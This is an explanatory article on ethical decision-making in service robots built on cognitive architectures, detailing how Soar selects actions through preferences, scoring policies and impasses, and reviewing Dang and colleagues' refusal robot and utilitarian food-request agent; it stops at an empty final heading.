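# Ethical decision-making in cognitive architectures for service robots

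## Service robots, cognitive architectures and ethical choice

When a person with diabetes asks a home robot for a sugary drink, the robot's software must choose whether to bring it, refuse, offer water instead or call a relative. Research on ethical decision-making in service robots covers the study and design of software that makes such choices. Before the robot acts, the software compares its possible actions by their effect on the people around it, or checks them against moral rules. Some researchers build these robots on cognitive architectures, which are general frameworks of memory, learning and decision modelled on the human mind. Van Dang, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot*, described such a robot, which selects a food item or recommends an alternative to suit the user's health.

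The philosopher James Moor used nearly the same case in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* in 2009. He wrote that a robot may be competent to judge what someone should have for her next meal, but that she would probably still prefer, with good reason, to decide for herself. We therefore need to ask whether the robot judges the drink's effects correctly and also whether that judgement is the robot's to make.

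### Service robots and their conflicts

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision of the international standard, defines a service robot as a robot in personal or professional use that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". Its examples of personal tasks include serving items, physical support, cooking and cleaning. The definition excludes industrial robots and, strictly, medical robots, though the International Federation of Robotics counts medical robots with service robots in its sales statistics, according to its *Service robots*. Under the standard, every robot has some autonomy, meaning that it can do its task from its own sensing without human intervention, and service robots range from partly to fully autonomous. A robot with less human supervision has to make more of the moral choices itself.

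Most of these choices look like routine tasks. In the drink example, the user's health conflicts with her wishes. Two residents may call for help at once when the robot can go to only one. A man who has fallen before may want the robot's camera off in his bedroom, where the camera is most likely to be needed.

Scheutz and Malle (2014) worked through a harder case in *Think and Do the Right Thing*. A care robot looks after a largely immobile person at home. It has a duty to minimize her pain and a duty to get a remote supervisor's permission before giving her any medicine. She is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The drug would be harmless, but the robot can't reach the supervisor because the connection is down.

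Scheutz and Malle put the problem in deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Write O for "it is obligatory that" and ◇ for "it is physically possible that". A moral dilemma then consists of three statements:

- O*A*
- O*B*
- ¬◇(*A* ∧ *B*)

Here *A* is giving the drug and *B* is withholding it. These statements contradict each other once we add two common principles: that a duty to do *A* and a duty to do *B* imply a duty to do both, and that "ought implies can" (O*A* → ◇*A*). The robot would then have a duty to do both, which is impossible, so one duty must be dropped.

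Scheutz and Malle suggest that the robot could use "ought implies can" to resolve its dilemma. It cannot obtain permission, so it has no duty to obtain it, and it may then also drop the ban on medicating without permission. The last step seems too quick, because the robot can still obey the ban by withholding the drug. The ban also presumably exists for cases where nobody is available to give permission.

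In a companion chapter, *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz argued that any everyday decision involving several people can turn into a case of this kind. Changing who gets hurt by which action turns an ordinary delivery into a moral problem. Scheutz shows that such conflicts can arise anywhere but does not estimate how often they do, which a designer would want to know when deciding how much machinery to build.

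### What a cognitive architecture is

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, defines a cognitive architecture as the task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies an agent's knowledge. A robot that moves from a kitchen to an airport therefore needs different knowledge but can keep the same architecture. Soar has a working memory for the present situation and three kinds of long-term memory: procedural (how to do things), semantic (facts) and episodic (past experiences). In the kitchen, working memory would hold the request and the can on the shelf. Semantic memory could supply the user's diabetes, and episodic memory could supply the similar drink she had an hour ago. Procedural rules would combine this information.

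A fixed program, by contrast, pairs each request with a response the programmer foresaw. It also has memory and control, but *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) reports Laird's view that an architecture must also develop over time and use its knowledge efficiently on new tasks.

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal. A cognitive architecture does more than this, including determining when planning is worthwhile. In Soar, planning is one option for an agent when its knowledge fails to settle the next step, a state called an impasse, and there is no separate planning module. Puigbo, Pumarola and Tellez, in *Controlling a General Purpose Service Robot By Means Of a Cognitive Architecture*, gave a humanoid robot a set of simple skills, such as navigating, grasping and recognising people, and let Soar choose among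 them to carry out a spoken command, without a traditional planner.

The contrast with a trained neural network is less clear. A network learns numerical weights from examples, and its knowledge is spread across them, whereas Soar's rules and facts are mostly symbols that a person can read. Yet some cognitive architectures consist of neuron-like networks, and most of those begun since the 2000s are hybrids. In 2016, Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their review of 84 architectures because its techniques mainly solved practical problems and did not form a unified framework. Large language models have since handled so many kinds of tasks that breadth no longer separates the two approaches. A better distinction is whether a person can find and edit the piece of knowledge behind a choice.

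Estimates put the number of cognitive architectures at around three hundred. Four matter most for ethical robots:

- Soar dates from the early 1980s. Its rules propose, evaluate and apply operators, which are candidate actions or reasoning steps, and a fixed procedure selects one.
- ACT-R is, with Soar, the oldest and most widely used. Its researchers concentrate on modelling human cognition and connecting the model to brain structures.
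- LIDA draws on Global Workspace Theory, according to which many mental processes compete to have their contents broadcast to all the others.
- DIARC is the robot architecture of Scheutz's group at Tufts University. It runs scripts of actions towards a goal, and a script can carry a list of forbidden actions.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos warn against confusing an architecture with the agents built in it. For instance, Soar has no real perceptual system for physical sensors, but Rosie, an agent built in Soar, does. The same caution applies to ethics. Nothing in Soar's decision procedure favours a healthy user over a sick one, and an agent's ethics come from the people who write its rules and supply its numbers.

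### Implicit, explicit and full ethical agents

Moor sorted machines by the role ethics plays in how they work. The lowest category includes any machine whose actions have good or bad effects on people, even a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. His examples are cash machines that pay out the right amount and cockpit devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has this ability, along with consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor thought robot builders should aim for explicit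 agents because full ones may never exist and implicit ones are not enough.

Scheutz agrees, arguing that built-in safeguards cover only the situations their designers foresaw. He imagines a cat sitting on a stopped robot vacuum cleaner. When the machine starts up, the cat leaps off and sprains an ankle. In another example, a warehouse robot halts to avoid a worker, who runs into it because it halted. Neither robot registers that it has done harm, so neither can learn from it.

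Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), classed his own robot as explicit because it simulates the consequences of each possible next action and chooses by rules that minimise harm. He also called it an "ethical zombie" because it has no choice about following those rules and cannot justify what it did. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all.

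Whether a kitchen robot is called an "agent" makes little difference to someone building it, though it may matter a good deal for who takes the blame. The useful part of Moor's scheme is its distinction between a robot that merely stops when a person steps in front of it and one that represents "this drink would harm her" and "she wants it" as considerations it can compare.

### Three families of ethical theory

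A robot needs a standard for comparing considerations, and designers have mostly taken theirs from moral philosophy. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 such machines and sorts them by the type of moral theory behind them.

Utilitarian evaluation ranks options by the total welfare they are likely to produce. Welfare means how well a person's life or health goes, which may differ from what she asks for. For the drink, a utilitarian robot would estimate the effect on her blood sugar, her enjoyment and perhaps her anger at a refusal, then give each option a utility score and choose the highest-scoring one. It is hard to decide how far ahead to follow the consequences, what to measure, and whether one person's loss can be added to another's gain. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. Tolmeijer and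 colleagues found that nearly all consequentialist machines assess each act individually and do not look for general rules that would maximise welfare in the long run.

Deontological evaluation checks whether an action fits the relevant duties and prohibitions. For example, a kitchen robot might have one rule never to serve a user food her doctor has ruled out and another to respect an adult's decisions about her own body. These rules conflict when the user asks for such food. Designers can rank the rules, but the right order is often unclear, and each exception makes a rule longer.

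Virtue-based evaluation concerns the character that an action expresses, such as kindness or honesty. It is hard to say what character a machine has, or to infer a virtue from a few actions without knowing the reasons behind them. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that researchers had seldom tried this approach. Stenseke's (2025) doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots*, is an exception and proposes a virtue-based framework for artificial moral cognition.

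Opinions differ on which family of ethical theory is easiest to build into a robot. Winfield favours consequences, because a simulator can estimate them, and finds it much harder to see how to build in duties or virtues. Hajdas (2025) reviewed nine implementations in a Delft bachelor's thesis, *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, found that rules and constraints were the most common choice, and suggested that they are comparatively easy to implement. Both may be right about the systems they have in mind, since a robot with a good simulator can easily estimate consequences and an architecture made of if-then rules can easily encode prohibitions. Some designs combine the two, for example by following rules and considering welfare only when the rules conflict.

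### From perception to action

Whichever theory its designers choose, the robot has to turn what it perceives into movement or speech. Every design needs the same sequence of steps to do this, and a failure in an early step undermines all the later ones.

1. Perceive the situation. The robot has to identify the drink and the person, and also notice that the request raises a moral issue. Scheutz regards this recognition as the machine's first problem. A robot that hears only "fetch the can" will never start to weigh anything.
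2. List the options. If the list holds only "bring" and "refuse", no ethical theory, however refined, will come up with "offer the sugar-free one".
3. Evaluate each option by scores, by rules or by both. Some of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed stop here and deliver a verdict such as "acceptable" without choosing anything.
4. Select one. This includes having something to do when every option is bad.
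5. Act, and explain the choice. Scheutz and Malle expect a robot to justify itself in terms that people find acceptable, above all when it has broken a norm. Moor thought a robot's justifications the most credible evidence of its competence, because people disagree too much about ethics for a simple comparison with human decisions to settle it.

Selecting an action is harder than it looks, as Scheutz shows by patching a simple robot step by step. The robot follows the rule "in situation *S*, do *A*", but *A* is wrong in *S*. If its designers add a list of forbidden actions that includes *A*, the robot may stand still, which can also be wrong. If they forbid "do nothing" as well, some situations will leave the robot with no permitted action. It could then fall back on the action with the highest utility score, but that score may reflect battery use and travel time and not harm.

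Scheutz finds that the obvious remedy, adding moral value to the score, also causes problems. Suppose a robot can either carry a badly wounded person to hospital or call for help and wait. If carrying the person uses enough energy, waiting may score higher, although energy use should never count against a life. He concludes that the weight given to ordinary factors such as energy has to vary with the moral stakes, but leaves open how. Assigning a large enough value to a human life would solve this case, but someone would have to choose that value, as well as values for pain, privacy and dignity.

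### Why researchers use cognitive architectures

*Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics* (Bickley and Torgler, 2022) makes the fullest case. The two economists argue that people need to understand how a machine reached a wrong choice to correct it and prevent a repeat. An architecture with distinct parts for setting goals, planning and acting lets an investigator look for the part that went wrong, which helps to assign responsibility. They add that such a system can compare what it did with what it might have done, which is much of what people want to know when they ask why it acted as it did.

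Cognitive architectures are also attractive for their memory systems. The kitchen robot needs a medical fact, a record of the past hour and a rule about serving food. An architecture like Soar has a separate store for each and combines them in a common workspace. According to Hajdas, a system that resembles human cognition may also interpret people's behavior better and give justifications they can follow.

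These arguments rest mostly on design. Hajdas judged cognitive architectures "conditionally suitable" for moral reasoning after finding only small, tightly bounded demonstrations, each on a different architecture. The case for inspection also has a limit that better demonstrations would not remove, because a readable trace covers only symbolic reasoning. If the camera software mistakes an ordinary cola for the sugar-free one, the trace will show a valid argument from a false premise, and the user will still get the wrong drink.

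## How Soar selects an action

A Soar agent can fire many rules at once, but it can have only one operator selected at a time in any state (Soar's term for its description of a situation). An ethical consideration therefore has to influence which operator the agent selects to have much effect on what the robot does. The design is based on the hypothesis, stated in the Soar manual, that all deliberate, goal-directed behaviour consists of selecting operators and applying them to a state.

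### One decision cycle

Suppose the user asks the kitchen robot for a cola and the can is on a shelf across the room. Soar will repeat the same short cycle many times before she gets it. Nason and Laird, in *Soar-RL* (2004), divide the cycle into seven stages:

1. **Input.** New sensor data, such as the position of the can, enter working memory.
2. **Elaboration.** Rules draw conclusions from the data. In an example of Laird's, a rule checks whether an object is within eight inches and, if so, marks it as close enough to pick up. An ethical rule could work in the same way, combining "she has diabetes" and "this drink contains sugar" into "this drink would harm her".
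3. **Proposal.** Rules propose operators that suit the situation. If the robot can see the can, is facing it, is not yet close enough and has a clear path, a rule proposes moving forward.
4. **Evaluation.** Other rules compare the proposed operators and create preferences for or against them.
5. **Selection.** A fixed decision procedure works through the preferences and selects one operator, or reaches an impasse.
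6. **Application.** Rules that match the selected operator carry it out, for example by creating a "move forward" command.
7. **Output.** Soar sends the command to the motors, and the cycle starts again.

Stages 2 to 4 overlap. All rules whose conditions hold fire in parallel, and Soar moves on to selection only when no more rules are firing or withdrawing their results. A rule about obedience therefore can't override a rule about health just because the programmer wrote it first.

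Proposals and preferences last only while the conditions that produced them hold. If a child steps in front of the robot, the path is no longer clear and the proposal to move forward disappears. Soar also rechecks the preferences while it applies an operator. If it would now choose a different operator, it drops the current one and selects a replacement at the next selection stage.

No single rule can carry out an action as large as "fetch the cola". When Soar selects such an operator, it opens a substate, a second workspace in which it selects smaller operators. In Laird's version, the robot fetches an object by remembering its present location, finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning. Some of these steps break down further, ending in movements of the wheels and gripper.

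Each substate has its own preferences, so a moral check on "fetch" does not automatically cover the steps chosen in substates to carry it out. The robot might approve the errand and then take a route through a bedroom with its camera on. Rules in Soar's top state can catch this by monitoring commands from substates, because all contact with sensors and motors passes through the top state.

### The REEM robot

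The humanoid robot REEM is a real-world example of this. It weighs about 90 kilograms, has 22 degrees of freedom and runs for about eight hours on a charge. In *Using a cognitive architecture for general purpose service robot control*, Puigbo, Pumarola and colleagues (2015) tested it in a mock home modelled on RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots.

REEM had ten skills and 77 rules. In their earlier paper, Puigbo and colleagues listed skills including searching for an object, grasping it, delivering it, following a person and memorising a face. Each skill is an operator. One rule proposes it, another sends the command once Soar has selected it, and one or more others update the robot's model of the world when the skill succeeds or fails.

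When someone said "bring me a drink", software outside Soar detected that the command was incomplete and asked which drink. The answer became a goal, written as a description of how the world should be. Soar then selected skills one after another to go to the location, search for the energy drink, grasp it, return and deliver it. If a can was missing from its usual place, the failure would lead Soar to select the search skill.

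The user had chosen the drink before Soar selected an action, and none of the ten skills let the robot refuse or suggest something else. Later teams built Soar robots that can do both by adding operators and rules.

Puigbo and colleagues also gave REEM a new goal, "empty the kitchen table". They added the verb to its vocabulary and defined the goal as a state in which no object is on the table. REEM picked up a jar of marmalade and put it in the trash bin, which the researchers had chosen as the destination. It would have done the same with a full jar, or with someone's medicine if it could recognise and grasp it, because the goal required only that the table be empty.

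The tests also exposed weaknesses in selection. When nothing favoured one skill over another, REEM chose at random, and it sometimes went to the wrong place first. When a skill failed, REEM could not find out why. It registered that the world had not changed and selected the same skill again, possibly forever. Soar also could not detect that a goal was unreachable, so the team accepted only spoken commands that they believed the robot could complete.

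The researchers say completion is guaranteed because Soar keeps selecting steps until it reaches the goal. This is true only if the robot's skills eventually succeed. If they keep failing, a care robot could go on trying to reach a fallen resident behind a locked door and never call for help. A programmer who anticipates this case can fix it by adding a rule that proposes calling someone after two failed attempts.

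### Preferences and their order

The decision procedure handles preferences in eight steps, in the order the Soar manual gives. The symbols are the ones programmers write in rules.

| Step | Preference | What the procedure does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require (!) | Selects a required operator at once, if there is exactly one and no rule prohibits it |
| 2 | Acceptable (+) | Collects the operators that rules have proposed |
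| 3 | Prohibit (~) | Removes prohibited operators |
| 4 | Reject (-) | Removes rejected operators |
| 5 | Better (>), worse (<) | Removes any operator that is worse than another candidate |
| 6 | Best (>) | Keeps only the "best" operators, if there are any |
| 7 | Worst (<) | Removes the "worst" operators, unless all are "worst" |
| 8 | Indifferent (=), with or without a number | Chooses among the operators left, if all are indifferent to one another |

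"Better" and "worse" compare two operators, while "best" and "worst" describe a single operator. If only one operator is left after any of steps 4 to 7, Soar selects it and the procedure ends.

Suppose rules propose five operators in response to the request for a cola: bring the cola, bring a sugar-free cola, bring water, call a relative and do nothing. One rule prohibits the cola because of the user's diabetes, so Soar removes it at step 3. Another ranks the sugar-free cola better than calling a relative, so Soar removes the call at step 5. A third marks doing nothing as worst, so Soar removes it at step 7. The sugar-free cola and the water remain, with scores of 8 and 5. Soar uses the scores only at this point, so it would have removed the ordinary cola even if its score had been 1,000.

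Soar treats "prohibit" and "reject" preferences as vetoes and "better" preferences as a ranking. Numeric preferences are scores that Soar compares only among the remaining options. Laird recommends combining preferences this way for safety. A robot can have fixed rules against collisions from the start and use learned scores only where those rules leave a choice.

The order also has a drawback, because a later step cannot outweigh an earlier one. If a rule ranks the healthier drink as better, a trivial gain in health takes priority over any amount of enjoyment. A designer who wants to trade health against enjoyment has to express both as numbers. The designer is already making a moral decision when choosing which considerations to encode as vetoes or rankings and which as scores.

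"Reject" and "prohibit" both remove an operator from the list, but only "prohibit" can block an operator that another rule requires. Step 1 comes before both filters and checks a required operator only for a "prohibit" preference, so an operator that one rule rejects and another requires is selected. If a designer writes a moral veto as "reject", a rule written for some other purpose may override it.

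A "prohibit" preference keeps an operator from being selected, but it does not settle a conflict between duties. One way to write Scheutz and Malle's painkiller dilemma in Soar is to both require and prohibit the operator "give the painkiller". The procedure then reaches an impasse at step 1 and selects nothing. Adding preferences can't resolve this kind of impasse. One of the two rules has to withdraw its preference, for example because the supervisor's permission arrives. Soar detects the contradiction but has no built-in way to determine which duty should give way.

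Soar applies preferences that compare two options before preferences that rate a single option. If one rule marks the cola as best and another ranks water better than the cola, Soar selects the water. Soar's developers concede that this is counterintuitive, but argue that knowledge about how two options compare should count for more than knowledge about one of them alone.

### Choosing between scores

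When Soar reaches the scores, it chooses by a selection policy that the designer can change. Nason and Laird used the Boltzmann rule, which makes higher-scoring operators more likely but not certain. If *S_i* is the total score of operator *i* and *T* is a positive number called the temperature, the probability of selecting *i* is:

P(i) = exp(S_i/T) / Σ_j exp(S_j/T)

The denominator sums over all the remaining operators. With the sugar-free cola at 8 and the water at 5, the probability of choosing the cola simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(−3/*T*)), because it depends only on the difference of 3. At *T* = 1, exp(−3) is about 0.05, so Soar chooses the cola about 95% of the time. At *T* = 25, exp(−0.12) is about 0.89, and the probability falls to about 53%.

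Randomness is useful to an agent that learns its scores from experience, because the agent has to try options it currently rates low to find out whether it has underrated them. A robot that is supposed to maximise welfare needs a greedy policy instead, which always selects the option with the highest score. Random selection would sometimes make the robot bring the user a drink that it estimates will do less good than another, and it has no utilitarian reason to do that.

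By default, Soar chooses each option with a probability proportional to its score, as the source code in Soar's *exploration.h File Reference* (2012) shows. If the scores total 13, an option worth 8 has an 8 in 13 chance of being chosen, whereas a greedy policy would always choose the highest-scoring option. The page for Soar's *decide* command calls this default "softmax", a term that in machine learning usually means the Boltzmann formula. Soar offers the Boltzmann rule as a separate setting, with a default temperature of 25.

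A third policy, epsilon-greedy, picks the option with the highest score except in a small fraction of choices (epsilon), when it picks at random from all the options. The table compares the policies for scores of 8 and 5.

| Policy | Chance of choosing the better option | Average score obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax (Soar's default) | 62% | 6.85 |
| Boltzmann, *T* = 25 | 53% | 6.59 |
| Boltzmann, *T* = 1 | 95% | 7.86 |
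| Epsilon-greedy, epsilon = 0.1 | 95% | 7.85 |
| Epsilon-greedy, epsilon = 0 | 100% | 8.00 |

According to the manual's chapter on *Reinforcement Learning*, softmax remains the default for compatibility with older programs, and designers should change to epsilon-greedy or Boltzmann when they turn learning on. Before version 9.3.2, Soar switched to epsilon-greedy automatically. A designer who wants a welfare-maximising robot has to choose epsilon-greedy and set epsilon to zero, since its default is 0.1. If two options then tie for the highest score, Soar picks between them at random, which may be as fair as any other method when two residents have equal claims.

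Softmax does even worse when scores represent harms. In the 2012 code, it ignores negative scores if any option has a positive one, and picks at random if none does. A robot choosing between making one resident wait (−1) and letting another fall (−100) would therefore let the resident fall half the time. The current *decide* page describes a different rule, under which a single score of zero or less makes the whole choice random, so an option scored +8 would be no more likely to be chosen than one scored −100. It would be wise to test the installed version before relying on either account.

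Softmax also depends on where the scale starts. If 100 is added to both drinks' scores, they become 108 and 105, and softmax chooses the better drink only 51% of the time. Welfare scores seldom have a natural zero, so the robot's behaviour would depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. The Boltzmann rule avoids this problem but is sensitive to units, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. Neither change affects which drink a greedy policy chooses.

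Designers can also avoid the selection policy by writing a rule that compares two scores and creates a "better" preference for the higher-scoring operator, which settles the choice at step 5. Soar's "first" and "last" policies are deterministic too, but they ignore the scores and take whichever operator comes first or last in the list. Readers can't tell from published utility scores what a Soar robot will do unless the designers also report the policy.

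### Summing and averaging reasons

When several rules attach numbers to the same operator, Soar adds the numbers by default. Nason and Laird give the example of an agent in a maze evaluating a move east. One rule gives the move −0.82 based on the agent's location and destination, and another gives it −5 because there is a monster to the east, for a total of −5.82.

Soar can also average the values of the reasons for an action instead of adding them, and this can reverse a decision. Suppose a robot has two reasons to offer a user sugar-free cola, that it will quench her thirst and that it will keep her blood sugar steady, and each has a value of 4. Its one reason to bring ordinary cola, that she asked for it, has a value of 6. Adding the values selects the sugar-free cola, 8 to 6, but averaging them selects the ordinary cola, 6 to 4.

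| Option | Reasons | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar-free cola | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Ordinary cola | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The sugar-free cola wins if Soar sums the values but loses if it averages them. Summing fits utilitarian evaluation better, because separate benefits should add up. Averaging can make an extra benefit count against an action. If bringing the ordinary cola had a second benefit worth 2, for example, its average would fall from 6 to 4.

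Summing can also count one harm twice, as when one rule subtracts 5 for "contains sugar" and another subtracts 5 for "unsuitable for diabetics". The more rules a programmer writes about a topic, the more weight that topic gets. Averaging makes sense when the numbers are different estimates of the same thing, such as two nurses' ratings of one risk. Soar applies a single setting to all numeric preferences, so a designer who needs both methods has to do some of the arithmetic in rules. An agent that learns its scores has to use summing, because Soar's learning mechanism doesn't work correctly otherwise.

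A sum treats each reason separately, which seems to bring back Scheutz's problem of energy use counting against a life. Soar can avoid this by adding a condition to the rule that subtracts points for battery use, so that it applies only when nobody is in danger. When someone is badly wounded, the rule doesn't fire and energy use isn't counted. This makes the weight of one factor depend on another, as Scheutz wanted, but the programmer has to foresee each such dependence and write it in.

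### Impasses and slower deliberation

Everything so far happens quickly, through rules that fire in parallel. Slower deliberation begins when the decision procedure reaches an impasse. The Soar manual distinguishes four kinds:

- A tie impasse occurs when several operators are left and the preferences don't separate them.
- A conflict impasse occurs when rankings contradict each other, for instance when one rule puts health above the user's wishes and another puts her wishes above health.
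- A constraint-failure impasse occurs when rules require two operators at once, or require and prohibit the same one.
- A no-change impasse occurs when there is no operator to select, or when the selected one does not take effect at once. The second case is often harmless, since a robot crossing a room has to wait until it arrives.

Soar responds by opening a substate to resolve the impasse. There, the agent can use any reasoning available to it. It can recall a similar case, simulate the results of each option or ask someone for advice. A care robot, for example, could ask the patient or a nurse.

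*Part V* of Soar's tutorial explains how an agent can break a tie between operators by looking ahead. For each tied operator, the agent copies the current situation, applies the operator to the copy and evaluates the result. It then converts the evaluations into preferences in the original state, which settle the choice. The tutorial recommends this for tasks in which an agent can't undo its actions, and serving someone a drink is one of them. Soar comes with general rules for copying and comparing, while the programmer supplies the model of what each action does and the standard for judging the outcome.

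The search can end too early. If the agent finds that one operator leads directly to the goal, it may mark that operator as best and stop before evaluating the others. A robot whose goal is "the user has a cola" could find that bringing the cola achieves this and never consider the user's health. To prevent this, the designer has to make the user's health part of the goal.

Numeric scores can prevent deliberation from starting. A numeric preference also counts as an "indifferent" preference, so operators that all have scores never tie, even at 8 and 7.99, and Soar chooses between them using its selection policy. The tutorial advises programmers to mark options as indifferent only when they know that neither is better, not when they don't know which is. Rough welfare scores don't meet that standard, because they are guesses. A designer who wants the robot to deliberate about close calls needs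 a rule that detects them, such as one that withholds the scores when they are within a point of each other.

A robot facing an emergency may not have time to deliberate. An agent can monitor how long it has spent in a substate and settle for a less than ideal choice, or even a random one. It also responds to changes in the world while deliberating. If the user gets up and takes a bottle of water herself, Soar retracts the drink proposals and removes the substate, since there is no longer a choice to make.

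When a substate produces an answer, Soar can store it as a new rule, a process called chunking. When a similar situation arises, the rule fires at once and no impasse occurs. The rule's conditions come from the facts examined during deliberation. Suppose the robot decided not to bring sugary drinks to a user with diabetes without checking her current blood sugar. The resulting rule would also apply when her blood sugar is dangerously low and she needs a sugary drink. According to Laird, Soar does not use chunking when a substate's decisions depended on numeric preferences, so conclusions reached by comparing scores do not become fixed rules this way.

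### What the programmer supplies

Soar has no built-in ethical concepts. The names that programmers use in rules have no meaning to the architecture. The Soar manual illustrates this with toy blocks, which could be called "chandeliers" without changing how the program works. Likewise, a robot would behave the same if its programmer replaced the word "harm" with "chandelier" in every rule.

Soar defines "require" and "prohibit" in terms of achieving a goal, although they sound like moral terms. The agent must select a required operator to achieve its goal, and it can't achieve its goal if it selects a prohibited one. A moral prohibition, by contrast, often applies when breaking it would achieve the goal. Designers can still use "prohibit" for moral purposes because Soar blocks a prohibited operator regardless of the reason for the rule. This also means that a badly written rule could prohibit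 a robot from calling an ambulance.

Laird has worked on adding ethics to the architecture. Soar's *Publications* page lists a 2017 paper he wrote with Lauren Naylor on incorporating ethical constraints into a learning agent.

Soar's *decide* command lets people check and control which operator the agent selects. It can predict the next selection, and it fixes the random number generator so that the prediction holds if nothing else changes. Investigators can also set the random seed to repeat a test. The *decide* command can also force the agent to select a particular operator regardless of its preferences. Anyone with access to the command can therefore override every moral veto in the agent, as long as some rule has proposed the operator.

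## Soar robots that refuse commands and choose food

In 2017, Jong-Wook Kim's group at Dong-A University in Busan, South Korea, built a Soar robot that, unlike REEM, could refuse a command. The group, with doctoral student Chien Van Dang as lead author, then wrote a Soar agent that weighs a request for food against the health of the person asking.

### The refusal experiment

In *Implementation of a Refusable Human-Robot Interaction Task with Humanoid Robot*, Dang, Tran and colleagues (2017) first had to connect Soar to a robot that ran on ROS (Robot Operating System), in which separate programs called nodes send messages to one another. They put Soar in its own node, which copies incoming messages into Soar's input and publishes Soar's output.

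They first tested the connection with a quiz. One node sent a number from 0 to 9, Soar looked up the capital of the matching country in its semantic memory, and another node printed the answer. They then moved the system to a ROBOTIS-OP2, a small humanoid with a webcam, and gave it six spoken commands: "stand", "down" (sit), "yes" (nod), "no" (shake the head), "go" (walk forward) and "stop". The robot could also recognise shapes held up to the camera. An X meant the situation was dangerous, and an O meant it was safe.

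Four pairs of rules, one pair for each operator, dealt with the shapes.

| What the robot detects | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| An X or a triangle | Disables walking, so the robot stops |
| No shape | Keeps the robot walking or standing, as before |
| An O | Makes the robot walk forward |
| "Go", after an X or a triangle | Disables walking and plays a spoken refusal |

The robot first obeyed all six commands. After Dang and colleagues showed it the X, it refused only "go", saying "Sorry, I cannot do it". When they showed it the O, it walked again and obeyed every later command. They also mixed the commands and marks in arbitrary order, and the robot still responded as they had intended.

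The experiment showed that a Soar agent on a physical robot can combine what it hears with what it sees and act against an order. The robot also remembers the danger, so it keeps refusing after the X has left its view and stops refusing only when it detects an O. This is a sensible default because turning the camera away doesn't remove the hazard.

The demonstration showed much less about morality. Dang and colleagues describe the X as a sign of "an abnormal or immoral situation", but their example is a robot standing at the edge of a table, where the robot itself is the main thing at risk. None of the four rule pairs mentions edges, falls or people. The designers decided what an X meant, and whoever held up the card decided when it applied. If the team had swapped the two marks in the rules, the robot would have refused to walk across a safe floor and walked off the table when someone held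 up an X. In Moor's scheme, the robot is therefore closer to the cash machine than to an explicit ethical agent.

The rule for the O also treats permission as an instruction. The robot walks forward whenever it detects an O, even though the mark means only that it is safe to walk. A care robot needs to distinguish permission from instruction, or it will walk down every clear corridor.

Briggs and Scheutz had earlier used DIARC to decide whether a robot should accept or reject a command, according to categories of excuse. Dang and colleagues chose Soar partly because they thought DIARC lacked the semantic and episodic memories that ethical reasoning needs. They may be right, but their own refusal rules use neither kind of memory, so their experiment doesn't test this claim.

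More recent agents decide for themselves when to depart from a task. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compared five agents that could rescue victims as well as do an assigned task, sometimes by entering hazardous regions that the norms forbade. The purely utilitarian agent broke the most norms and completed the fewest assigned tasks. An agent bound by the norms completed 81% of its tasks, against 73% for an "amoral" agent that pursued only the task. An agent that combined both kinds of reasoning broke no norms and still rescued more victims than the utilitarian one. So an agent that refuses some actions can be more useful to the person giving the orders, at least where the norms keep it away from real hazards.

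### A utilitarian agent for food requests

Unlike the refusal robot, the group's next agent compared possible responses with one another. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2017) presented it in a four-page conference paper, *Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory*. Hajdas describes how the agent works, and Tolmeijer and colleagues outline the scoring.

According to Hajdas, the agent ran as a computer simulation and received the users' health data at the start of each run. Simulated family members then asked it for food. It could obey, partially obey by suggesting a different food, or disobey, and it chose the response with the highest utility score.

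Tolmeijer and colleagues report that each possible action received a utility value for each of the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The agent executed the action with the highest total. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to allow one to come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey humans unless that would break the first law, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Neither review gives the utility values or the method the team used to set them.

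Adding the values together lets a large enough value for obedience outweigh a value for harm, whereas in Asimov's version the first law always comes first, so no amount of obedience can justify harm. The agent is also an odd utilitarian, since obedience is not a form of welfare. One could defend the design by treating obedience as a stand-in for the pleasure and independence a person gets from having her request met, but this fails when she asks for something she won't enjoy, or when one family member orders food for another.

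The middle response, offering an alternative, is probably the most useful part of the design. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) compares a care-home robot to a guide dog, which learns to disobey unsafe commands. It also warns that flatly refusing to bring a resident cigarettes may cause the resident to lose face, even where the home forbids smoking. Suggesting an alternative avoids some of that embarrassment.

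None of the 2017 agent's three responses involves asking a person for help, and it had to settle every request from the health data it received at the start. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes a test scenario in which a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre supports patients with diabetes who must follow a strict diet. This robot can call a nurse or physician when a situation looks risky.

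Hajdas found that the team counted a run as successful if the agent ranked the actions and selected the one with the highest score. This checks that the program works, but an agent whose scores favored dangerous actions would also pass. He found no detailed reason for the team's choice of utilitarianism. The team proposed adding deontological rules in later work.

### A worked example

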